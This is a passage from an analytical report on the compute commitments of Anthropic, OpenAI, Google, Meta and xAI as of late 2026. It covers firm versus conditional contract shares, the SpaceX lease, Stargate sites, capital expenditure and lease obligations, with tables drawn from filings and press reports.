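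Anthropic gave a different breakdown in November, saying that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion relates to contracts with "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". The other $681.6 billion, or 76 percent, has no such rights or conditions. This share is close to the 80 percent in the draft, but it covers far more suppliers and is based on a different test. A contract can be non-cancelable for Anthropic and still depend on whether the supplier gets a loan.

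Many of the conditions do concern the supplier. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, gives three examples:

- $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.
- Nscale has promised its "best efforts" to find financing.
- The AMD commitment depends on agreement over price, financing and capacity, among other things.

If all three contracts count in full, they make up about half of the $213.8 billion. Anthropic can't choose on its own to avoid this spending. It may have to pay all of it if the suppliers meet their conditions, and it loses the capacity if they don't.

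Little of the conditional money is due soon. Anthropic expects to pay a total of $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Of that, $4.3 billion is conditional, so about 94 percent of the first year's payments are firm.

The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom-related leases total $437 billion, about half of the $895.4 billion. Anthropic treats about $244 billion more as unconditional, but the exit terms of those contracts are mostly unreported, so the firm share of the total is harder to check.

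### The SpaceX lease

The SpaceX lease has grown faster than Anthropic's other large contracts, and it is also the easiest to leave. In five months its maximum value rose from $45 billion to $120.5 billion:

| Disclosed in | Maximum, $ billion | Monthly fee, $ billion | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2026 | 45 | 1.25 | Early November 2026 |
| September 2026 | 84.5 | Not reported | Mostly on 90 days' notice |
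| October 2026 | 120.5 | About 3.1 at full delivery | Early April and late May 2027 |

The fee is rising because Anthropic is renting more machines. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all of the capacity by December 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. SpaceX earned almost the same amount from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

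The right to leave on 90 days' notice starts only after an initial period. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the October terms split the lease into two agreements, one allowing notice from January 2027 and the other from March 2027. Under the earlier terms, either side could have given notice from about August 2026. Elon Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term, so the exit right isn't purely a concession to Anthropic.

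The firm part of the lease is much smaller than $120.5 billion. Suppose the full fee of $3.1 billion a month starts in December 2026 and Anthropic gives notice as early as it can:

1. If both agreements ended in early April, it would pay for about four months, or $12.4 billion.
2. If both ended in late May, it would pay for six months, or $18.6 billion.
3. Since one ends in April and the other in May, the actual amount lies between the two.

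That is 10 to 15 percent of the maximum, plus whatever Anthropic pays before December. If it gave notice later, Anthropic would still owe about three months of fees, or $9.3 billion, compared with $3.75 billion at the original price.

The cancelable months don't seem to be part of the $213.8 billion in conditional payments, possibly because neither side can cancel yet. If they were included, June to September 2027 alone would account for about $12 billion of the first year's conditional payments, but Anthropic puts those at only $4.3 billion. Anthropic may have left these months out of the $895.4 billion total. But if it counted them as firm, roughly $100 billion more of the total is avoidable, and the firm share falls from 76 to about 65 percent.

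### When the money is due

The 10 November amendment raised the amounts in each period slightly:

| Period | 2 November filing, $ billion | 10 November filing, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 | 380.9 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 | 449.3 |
| Total | 895.4 | 900.9 |

EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, which is the sum of the first two periods. The $380.9 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 averages $117 billion a year, about 1.7 times the amount due in the first year. The average then falls to $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045.

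This doesn't mean Anthropic expects to need less compute in the 2030s. Chip leases last about five years and the cloud contracts end between 2033 and 2036, so it will have to sign new leases and contracts to keep the same capacity.

If Anthropic paid its three minimum cloud commitments in equal monthly amounts, about $118 billion would fall due after 2030, leaving about $330 billion in other payments after that year. Some of the $330 billion is probably for chip leases that start late, but payments in the 2040s are more likely for buildings and power, since some of those contracts run for 20 years.

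### Anthropic Direct

Many of these long contracts probably belong to Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to lease chips itself and run them in dedicated data centers. In an ordinary cloud contract, one provider supplies the building, power and chips together. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic arranges them separately:

1. A partner finds the land and power and provides the building, and Anthropic commits to the site early.
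2. Anthropic commits to the chips later, when it knows more about what it needs.
3. It leases the chips, for five years in the case of the Broadcom leases.
4. A partner runs the data center on its behalf.

The first of these data centers started operating in 2026, and Fluidstack is one of the partners. Anthropic can run its models on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, so it can commit to a building before choosing the chips. That delays the most expensive decision, since accelerator racks make up about two thirds of a data center's cost. But Anthropic may owe rent on a building before it has chips to put inside.

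Forlini dates Anthropic's first Direct commitments to around 30 September 2026, which also looks too late. The first site was already operating when the prospectus came out in October, and Anthropic had announced its program with Fluidstack in November 2025.

The chip leases come to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, according to Forlini. These may be the same Broadcom-related leases listed at $161.2 billion in the September draft. But if interest explained the whole difference, the rate would be about 10 percent a year, above the 5.75 to 8.5 percent on the lease described earlier, so the larger figure probably includes other costs or more equipment.

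Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic plans to use on-site gas generation at some data centers and has agreed to pay for the fuel, with no upper limit. Some of its 20-year power and data center contracts have prices that rise every year. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center company's electricity payments, which it would owe only if that company didn't pay.

Anthropic still owns very little infrastructure, although it says it is building its own. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its leases that had not yet started reached $321.4 billion. It expects to spend more on its own assets over time.

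Anthropic also wants the new sites to replace its short-term compute, which it says costs significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors therefore expects the SpaceX lease to be the first that Anthropic gives up. SpaceX could end the lease before Anthropic does, since it can give notice from January 2027. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or cancelable contracts falls due after September 2027, so if SpaceX left early, Anthropic might have to wait months for much of the replacement capacity.

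## How much has OpenAI signed for, and how much is only planned?

OpenAI has signed contracts for computing capacity worth up to $730 billion and data center leases that could be worth roughly another $430 billion. It wants 30 gigawatts by 2030 and seems to have between half and two thirds of that under contract. These figures are less certain than Anthropic's because OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus. They come from suppliers' filings, company announcements and press reports about presentations to investors.

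### Why the totals run from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion

Some totals add up OpenAI's deals, while others forecast its spending by the end of 2030, including spending it has not yet signed for. The highest, $1.4 trillion, appears in *SB Energy Stock*, from the cryptocurrency news site Blockonomi. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares two of OpenAI's own forecasts, and Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reports one in between. Bernstein has estimated what the known deals will cost by 2030, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The newest count is in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the small market-news site AIStockWire.

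| Published in 2026 | Total, $ billion | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | More than 1,400 | Not given | "Infrastructure deals" | Blockonomi |
| February | About 600 | To 2030 | OpenAI's target for compute spending | Stan |
| July | 750 | To 2030 | OpenAI's forecast of compute spending | Hess |
| September | 856 | 2026 to 2030 | OpenAI's July forecast for computing power and infrastructure | Stan |
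| 9 November | 614 | To 2030 | Bernstein's estimate of spending under known deals | 杨 |
| 14 November | 730.4 | Full length of each contract | Signed contracts, including ceilings but not building leases | AIStockWire |

Blockonomi gives no breakdown of the $1.4 trillion, but the deals known at the time add up to nearly that much:

1. Nvidia's plan for 10 gigawatts comes to $500 billion at $50 billion per gigawatt, the cost that OpenAI executives gave in October 2025.
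2. AMD's 6 gigawatts come to $300 billion at the same cost.
3. Oracle's $300 billion, Microsoft's $250 billion and CoreWeave's $22 billion bring the sum to $1,372 billion.
4. Amazon's contract, which was smaller then than it is now, would bring it close to $1.4 trillion.

More than half of this sum is the assumed cost of building data centers rather than a contract price. It also counts some machines twice, because Nvidia's and AMD's chips go into data centers run by companies such as Oracle. The $1.4 trillion may also have come from a simpler calculation, since at $50 billion per gigawatt it would pay for 28 gigawatts, nearly the 30 that OpenAI wants by 2030. Under either calculation, OpenAI does not owe $1.4 trillion.

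OpenAI's forecast rose quickly during 2026. In February the company told investors it was targeting about $600 billion, which it presented as a reduction from earlier expectations. In July, press reports put the forecast at $750 billion. In September the Financial Times reported that a presentation prepared in July for a computing deal included a figure of $856 billion, 43 percent above the February target.

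The last two figures both seem to date from July, so the $106 billion gap between them is probably a difference in what they count rather than a further increase. The $856 billion figure includes infrastructure as well as computing power. Stan warns that the February target may also have been narrower, in which case part of the 43 percent rise comes from the change in definition.

Bernstein estimates that OpenAI will pay $614 billion by 2030 if every known deal runs on schedule. That is $136 billion less than the $750 billion forecast and $242 billion less than the $856 billion one. So no known contract covers between 18 and 28 percent of the planned spending, although OpenAI may have signed deals that it hasn't disclosed. Delays and cancellations would lower the $614 billion, because most payments start only as suppliers deliver capacity.

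All the forecasts stop before 2031, when Bernstein expects annual payments to peak at $184 billion. Adding that to the $614 billion gives $798 billion, more than AIStockWire counts for the full length of the contracts. Bernstein must therefore be including other deals, perhaps building leases or chip purchases.

### The deals and how binding they are

OpenAI's contracts with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion) make up 94 percent of the $730.4 billion. AIStockWire found no document that gives the cancellation terms for any of them, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is bound as firmly as Anthropic is by its minimum payments to cloud providers. The remaining $42.4 billion is for CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras, and OpenAI can cancel part of it. CoreWeave's share is up to $22.4 billion, with no guarantee that OpenAI will spend that much, and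 Cerebras's share is $20 billion.

The timing of these commitments is also vague. The $250 billion commitment to Microsoft dates from OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025 and has no published schedule, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. Oracle's contracts cover 6 gigawatts, most of which was still in development in September 2026. Amazon's contract is clearer, since it runs eight years and includes 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips.

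Deals with chipmakers are harder to value. AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of GPUs, the first due in late 2026, according to the certification company AI CERTs. Some of these chips will reach OpenAI through TensorWave, an AI cloud provider that uses only AMD hardware. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company agreed in November 2026 to provide 457 megawatts for six years.

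Neither TensorWave nor OpenAI disclosed a price. But the contract has almost exactly the same capacity and length as Anthropic's $45 billion contract with Nscale, which uses Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, so 457 megawatts would cost about $23 billion over six years. OpenAI will probably pay between $23 billion and $45 billion.

OpenAI also leases whole data centers from SB Energy, a developer that belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI (2026) announced the first lease in January, for 1.2 gigawatts in Milam County, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found the first building there under construction. An 8-gigawatt lease in Ohio followed in August, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). Construction in Ohio had not begun when SB Energy filed its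 prospectus, as Latitude Media (2026) reported in September.

The table adds the Nvidia plan of September 2025, which Lichtenberg (2025) described when the companies announced it.

| Date | Supplier | Capacity, GW | Price, $ billion | How binding | Latest known state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Oracle | 6 | About 300 | Contract; exit terms not disclosed | Mostly in development | AIStockWire, 鲍 and 张 |
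| September 2025 | Nvidia | At least 10 | None; Nvidia would invest up to 100 | Letter of intent | Nvidia ruled out investing the full amount | Lichtenberg |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | Not given | 250 | Contract; exit terms not disclosed | No published schedule | AIStockWire, 鲍 and 张 |
| 2025 | AMD | 6 | Not given | Supply deal; exit terms not disclosed | First gigawatt due in late 2026 | AI CERTs |
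| 2025 | Broadcom | 1.3 in fiscal 2027 | Not given | Not disclosed | Deployment of OpenAI's own chip planned | 鲍 and 张 |
| 2025 | CoreWeave | Not given | Up to 22.4 | Ceiling; partly cancelable | Not reported | 杨, AIStockWire |
| January 2026 | Cerebras | 0.75 | About 20 | Contract; partly cancelable | Not reported | AIStockWire |
| January 2026 | SB Energy, Texas | 1.2 | Not given | Lease | Under construction | OpenAI, Epoch AI |
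| Early 2026 | Amazon | 2 of Trainium | 138 | Contract; exit terms not disclosed | Enlarged from an earlier contract | 鲍 and 张 |
| August 2026 | SB Energy, Ohio | 8 | Not given | 20-year leases | Construction not begun in September | Kirkland & Ellis, Latitude Media |
| November 2026 | TensorWave | 0.457 | Not given | Six-year contract | First capacity due in early to mid-2027 | Dina |

### How the Nvidia plan changed

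On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI to support this. Over the next six months its executives gradually backed away from that amount:

- In December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement, according to Fortune (2025).
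- In early February Jensen Huang said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time", as Fortune (2026) reported.
- In March Huang said an investment of that size was "probably not in the cards", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). The reason Huang gave was that OpenAI planned to go public. Nvidia had invested $30 billion by then.

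The chip orders held up better than the investment. OpenAI secured 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity in late February, according to a headline listed with *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (Carroll, 2026). In August it chose Nvidia as the only chip supplier for the Ohio campus. Nvidia puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts, more than the 10 gigawatts in the original plan.

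Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes the guarantee as protection for the campus's owners if OpenAI fails to pay or becomes insolvent. If SB Energy then had to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would make up the difference, up to that limit. The amount is close to the original $100 billion investment, but OpenAI would have received that in cash, whereas Nvidia may never have to pay anything under the guarantee. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option to extend its support to the other 3.75.

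### What Stargate was, and what the name covers now

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture to build data centers. OpenAI set a goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. Spending $500 billion on 10 gigawatts would come to $50 billion per gigawatt.

The name has since become "a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls it a "long-term effort" with many partners and says financing and partnership structures "may evolve".

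On 29 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had passed its 10-gigawatt goal, having added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. The total counts capacity under signed contracts, not capacity already running. The project has also expanded beyond the venture's founding partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* attributes 2 of the new gigawatts to Amazon, which was not among them. A company chart that Carroll described six days before the announcement showed just over 8 gigawatts "identified", so the Amazon contract may have taken OpenAI past 10.

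The original venture's data centers are at seven American sites. Epoch AI checked them against satellite images and company documents in April 2026:

| Site | Planned site power, GW | Planned completion | Planned owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Mid to late 2026 | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Late 2028 | Oracle |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Late 2028 | Oracle |
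| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Late 2028 | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2028 | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Late 2028 | SoftBank |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Less than 0.3 | Unknown | SoftBank |

Only Abilene was running at the time, at about 0.6 gigawatts, and OpenAI had trained its GPT-5.5 model there. Lordstown is mainly a factory for servers and other data center equipment. OpenAI will use all of the sites but won't own the hardware at any of them, so it was never going to spend Stargate's $500 billion alone. OpenAI has dropped or paused some projects, including an expansion at Abilene.

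Oracle's $300 billion contract overlaps with Stargate's $500 billion. Its five sites total 8.1 gigawatts of site power. Epoch AI estimates that 1.4 gigawatts of IT power at Shackelford County require about 2 gigawatts of site power. At that ratio, the five sites have about 5.7 gigawatts of IT power, close to the 6 gigawatts in Oracle's contracts. Adding the two dollar figures therefore counts many of the same data centers twice.

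### The "10-gigawatt" lease in Ohio

In August 2026 OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a planned campus at a former uranium-enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. The computing equipment will get 8 gigawatts of power, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). The 10 gigawatts cited in Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) and other reports is the amount of new power generation planned for the site.

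OpenAI says the first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, mostly using existing power lines and substations. Construction would continue through 2032. The other 7.2 gigawatts need new power plants and transmission lines. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* lists permits and environmental reviews among the other conditions.

Under its Ohio deal with SB Energy, OpenAI will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports that the deal is divided into 17 leases. If SB Energy never builds the later phases, OpenAI presumably owes nothing for them, but it would have to find several gigawatts elsewhere.

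SB Energy's prospectus reports a data center backlog, meaning future revenue under signed contracts, of $430 billion for nearly 9 gigawatts. OpenAI's leases in Ohio and Texas seem to account for nearly all of it. Spread over 9 gigawatts and 20 years, the backlog comes to $2.4 billion per gigawatt per year, the same rate as in the TeraWulf and Riot leases. Ohio's share of the backlog would be about $380 billion.

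That figure is plausible but far from firm. Cape Fear Advisors found that SB Energy had no data center in operation when it filed, and that it calls its backlog "a hypothetical estimate". SB Energy expects to record only about $1 billion of the backlog as revenue within 24 months.

Filling 8 gigawatts with chips would cost an extra $208 billion, before any replacements, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks. OpenAI could recover some of its costs from its SB Energy warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), which TechRepublic reports are worth $5.5 billion.

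AIStockWire excludes building leases from its $730.4 billion figure to avoid counting the same capacity twice. Its separate list of leases totals $201 billion for all tenants, so it can't include the Ohio campus at a value close to SB Energy's estimate.

### Which gigawatts overlap

OpenAI's capacity milestones are for different stages and can't simply be added together:

| Milestone | Gigawatts | Stage | Overlap |
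|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.9 | Running | At most a third was at the Stargate sites |
| April 2026 | More than 10 | Contracted in the United States | Appears to include the Stargate sites and Amazon's 2 GW |
| August 2026 | 8 | Leased in Ohio | Comes on top of the 10 GW |
| 2030 | 30 | Planned | Should include all the others, except Ohio capacity due after 2030 |

Individual deals account fairly well for the April milestone. Oracle's 6 gigawatts, Amazon's 2, SB Energy's 1.2 in Texas and Cerebras's 0.75 add up to 9.95. CoreWeave's capacity or the small site at Lordstown would take the total past 10. OpenAI therefore seems to have counted cloud contracts and leases but not chip deals.

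OpenAI's growth in the 90 days before the announcement also suggests that chip deals don't count toward the goal. OpenAI described that growth as "more than 3GW", but it secured Amazon's 2 gigawatts and 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity in the same period. If chip deals counted, it would have added at least 7 gigawatts and probably would have reported a higher figure.

Adding up every capacity in the deals table gives nearly 36 gigawatts, more than OpenAI's entire plan for 2030. But chips and the buildings that house them are not separate capacity. Without Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, the sum falls to 18.4 gigawatts. Some of that will come too late for the 2030 target:

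1. The contracts outside Ohio provide 10.4 gigawatts.
2. If the Ohio campus grows at an even pace from 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2028 to 8 at the end of 2032, it will have 4.4 gigawatts at the end of 2030.
3. Together that makes about 15 gigawatts, or half of the 30.

Microsoft's contract would raise that share, but neither company has announced how many gigawatts it covers. At Epoch AI's cost estimate, the contract's $250 billion would pay for four to six gigawatts over the five to eight years that Bernstein considers typical of OpenAI's large contracts. That would bring the contracted capacity to around 20 gigawatts, leaving about 10 that OpenAI plans but doesn't appear to have signed for. Contracts outside the United States could reduce that remainder a little more. The estimate is rough because the capacity figures for the deals mix IT power with site power.

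To reach 30 gigawatts, OpenAI would have to grow its capacity about 1.7-fold each year from the end of 2025. That is slower than in 2024 and 2025, when its capacity tripled each year, but OpenAI would have to add much more per year, an average of 5.6 gigawatts.

### What OpenAI's prospectus could settle

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1 to regulators but had not decided when to go public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). As of early December 2026, OpenAI has not published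 a prospectus.

Nobody outside the companies can work out what share of OpenAI's commitments is firm, a figure that Anthropic reported as 76 percent for its own. It is unclear whether OpenAI must pay Microsoft the full $250 billion even if it uses less computing, or how much of the $300 billion for Oracle falls due if a site opens late. The contracts may also have conditions, as Anthropic's with Lambda and Nscale do.

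Suppliers' filings show only part of what OpenAI has signed for. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Oracle reported $664 billion of contracted revenue not yet earned as of 31 August 2026. OpenAI's contract makes up about 45 percent of that total if all of it is included. But suppliers usually report such revenue as one total for all customers, which doesn't show how much OpenAI owes in a given year or how it could end the contract.

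OpenAI's own total will probably be higher than $730.4 billion. By the same method, AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion for Anthropic, below the $900.9 billion in Anthropic's filing, which includes some leases that still depended on a landlord's financing or permits. If OpenAI also included its SB Energy leases, valued at the developer's own estimate, its total would be about $1.16 trillion.

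## How much computing do Google, Meta and xAI have?

Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, more than any other company. Meta owned about 2.3 million, and xAI used 600,000 to 700,000. These estimates from Epoch AI cover all the companies' uses of AI chips. Google and Meta probably give only about half of their computing capacity to the labs that build their frontier models. xAI has much less capacity than it built, because its owner, SpaceX, leases a large part of it to Anthropic.

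None of the three publishes a total like Anthropic's $900.9 billion. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, report their purchase contracts and leases separately, and the amounts include things other than AI compute. xAI is part of SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

Google, Meta and xAI own most of the machines they use, so capital expenditure is a better measure of their computing than of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Adding it to their purchase contracts would count some orders twice, because an order counts first as a contract and then, after delivery, as capital expenditure.

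| | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, July to September 2026 | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Capacity this would pay for at $40 billion per GW | 1.3 GW | 0.9 GW | 0.4 GW |
| AI chips at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | About 4 million running | About 2.3 million owned | 0.6–0.7 million in use |
| Share for its own frontier models at that time | Slightly under half | Roughly half | Nearly all |

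### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet spent more than twice as much on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, gives the last five quarters:

| Quarter | Capital expenditure, $ billion | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 24.0 | +83% |
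| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 27.9 | +95% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 35.7 | +107% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 44.9 | +100% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 51.4 | +114% |

The growth rates imply that Alphabet spent about $17 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and $22 billion in the second, which brings its total for that year to about $91 billion. It spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan. Its 2026 total should therefore be $195–205 billion, more than double that of 2025.

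If Alphabet kept spending at the rate it plans for the fourth quarter, it would spend $252–292 billion in 2027.

Google's businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover its capital expenditure. That spending reached $51.4 billion in the quarter, which *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) describes as a record, and equaled 121 percent of the cash from Alphabet's operations. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter, and bought back no stock.

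Meta's spending has roughly doubled too. In October 2025 it expected to spend $70–72 billion that year, according to Fortune's *meta revenue soars but so do ai expenses* (2025). Its first plan for 2026 was $115–135 billion. In April Meta (2026) raised this to $125–145 billion, and in July Meta (2026) raised the low end to $130 billion. By October the range was $135–145 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Meta's figures include principal payments on some leases, so they are slightly broader than Alphabet's.

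Not all of the money from these increases buys more computing. Meta attributed the April change mainly to higher component prices, so part of it pays for the same machines at a higher price. In October, Meta raised only the bottom of the range, by $5 billion, and the top has stayed at $145 billion since April, although InternetUA's *Компанія Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026) describes the October increase as substantial.

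Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the third quarter, nearly twice as much as a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Its free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion, the first negative quarter since Meta listed its shares in 2012, according to now財經's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*. Meta also announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it could sell to raise money.

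If Meta kept up its third-quarter pace, it would spend $140 billion in 2027. The investment bank Piper Sandler has raised its forecast for that year, while Wells Fargo considers the amount uncertain, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026).

SpaceX reports xAI's results in a segment it now calls Super Intelligence, which also includes advertising and the coding tool Cursor. The segment's capital expenditure was $16.4 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That is nearly half of what Meta spent, although the segment had less than an eighth of Meta's revenue. The segment had $2.18 of capital expenditure for every dollar of revenue, compared with 54 cents at Meta and 40 cents at Alphabet.

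At the working figure of about $40 billion per gigawatt, Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 would pay for about 5 gigawatts of capacity and Meta's for about 3.5. xAI would add about 1.6 gigawatts if it spent at its third-quarter rate for a year.

All three estimates could be far off. They are too high if much of the money goes to offices, ordinary servers or replacements for old chips. They are too low if the companies put many of their new chips in leased buildings, because servers and networks cost only about $26 billion per gigawatt. The new capacity may also start running a year or more after the companies pay for it.

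### What Google and Meta have promised to pay

Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. These include chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights. The filing also lists $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not yet started, which brings the sum to $1,054.9 billion. Rijo's total is $1.08 trillion, about $25 billion more, so it probably includes some smaller item as well.

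Google therefore owes about $154 billion, or 17 percent, more than Anthropic. Anthropic could owe more for compute alone only if at least that much of Alphabet's total were for other things, which seems unlikely. Meta owes less than Anthropic, so Google is the only one of these companies known to owe more. However, OpenAI may have passed both Google and Anthropic if its total, including the SB Energy leases, is about $1.16 trillion.

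The filing also lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Alphabet pays these only if someone else fails to. Its promise to cover Fluidstack's rent at sites for Anthropic is presumably one of them. Adding the guarantees to Alphabet's obligations would count the same rent twice, since the tenant owes it first.

Google's trillion-dollar obligations are easier to meet because its customers have committed to future payments too. Alphabet's revenue backlog is $567.7 billion, more than half the size of its obligations. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google make up about a fifth of the backlog, if Alphabet counts them in full. Another $16.8 billion of the backlog comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

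Meta's obligations nearly doubled in six months:

| Date in 2026 | Leases not yet started, $ billion | Non-cancelable contracts, $ billion | Sum, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 182.9 | 237.7 | 420.6 |
| 30 June | 279.0 | 349.3 | 628.3 |
| 30 September | 355.7 | 454.5 | 810.2 |

The March amounts come from a note in Meta's filing, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), and the June amounts from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026). The September amounts come from InternetUA's article, which cites Bloomberg.

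Press reports gave higher totals of nearly $700 billion in July and $825 billion in October. The first matches the June sum plus about $68 billion of data center leases that Meta signed in July. The second includes as much as $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years. Meta will owe less for that capacity if the provider sells some of it to other customers.

Meta's quarter-end sums rose by $182 billion. They are a better guide to how much Meta took on than the two press totals, which suggest about $125 billion in three months. The July leases account for most of the $77 billion growth in leases. Meta may have signed few others in August and September, or older leases may have started and dropped out of the count.

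According to Meta's filings, the leases start no later than 2036 and last from just over one year to 30 years, so Meta could still be paying for some of these buildings in the 2060s. InternetUA mistakenly gives 2036 as the year the leases end.

About $121.4 billion of Meta's contracts falls due in 2027, according to 金融界, up from $81.7 billion in the filing three months earlier. An AI wrote that article from third-party data, but its $81.7 billion figure matches the one Arkolith took from the filing. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026.

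Most of Meta's $454.5 billion in contracts is for AI infrastructure, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). The rest includes hardware such as headsets and smart glasses. Meta's obligations equal about three years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Alphabet's equal about two. Meta also has no cloud business like Google's, so it has to cover its payments mainly from advertising.

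Meta's and Google's leases give a rough idea of how much capacity they plan to add in rented buildings. The going rate is about $2.4 billion per gigawatt per year, or $48 billion per gigawatt over 20 years. At that rate, Meta's $355.7 billion would cover 7.4 gigawatts and Google's $130.5 billion would cover 2.7 gigawatts.

The estimate for Meta depends on how long its leases last. The same money would rent about 5 gigawatts if they averaged 30 years and nearly 10 if they averaged 15. Any leases for energy equipment would further reduce the capacity estimated for Google and Meta. The estimates also leave out buildings the companies own, which could matter more for Google.

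### Where Google's chips go

Google uses its TPUs for its own products, rents them to cloud customers and, more recently, sells them as complete systems. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total. Assuming new chips take three months to install, about 4 million were running.

That fleet probably drew 4 to 5 gigawatts. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts at the time. At the same ratio, Google's 4 million would need about 4.5 gigawatts and Meta's 2.3 million about 2.6 gigawatts. The estimate for Google is especially rough because its TPUs and OpenAI's Nvidia chips do different amounts of computing per watt.

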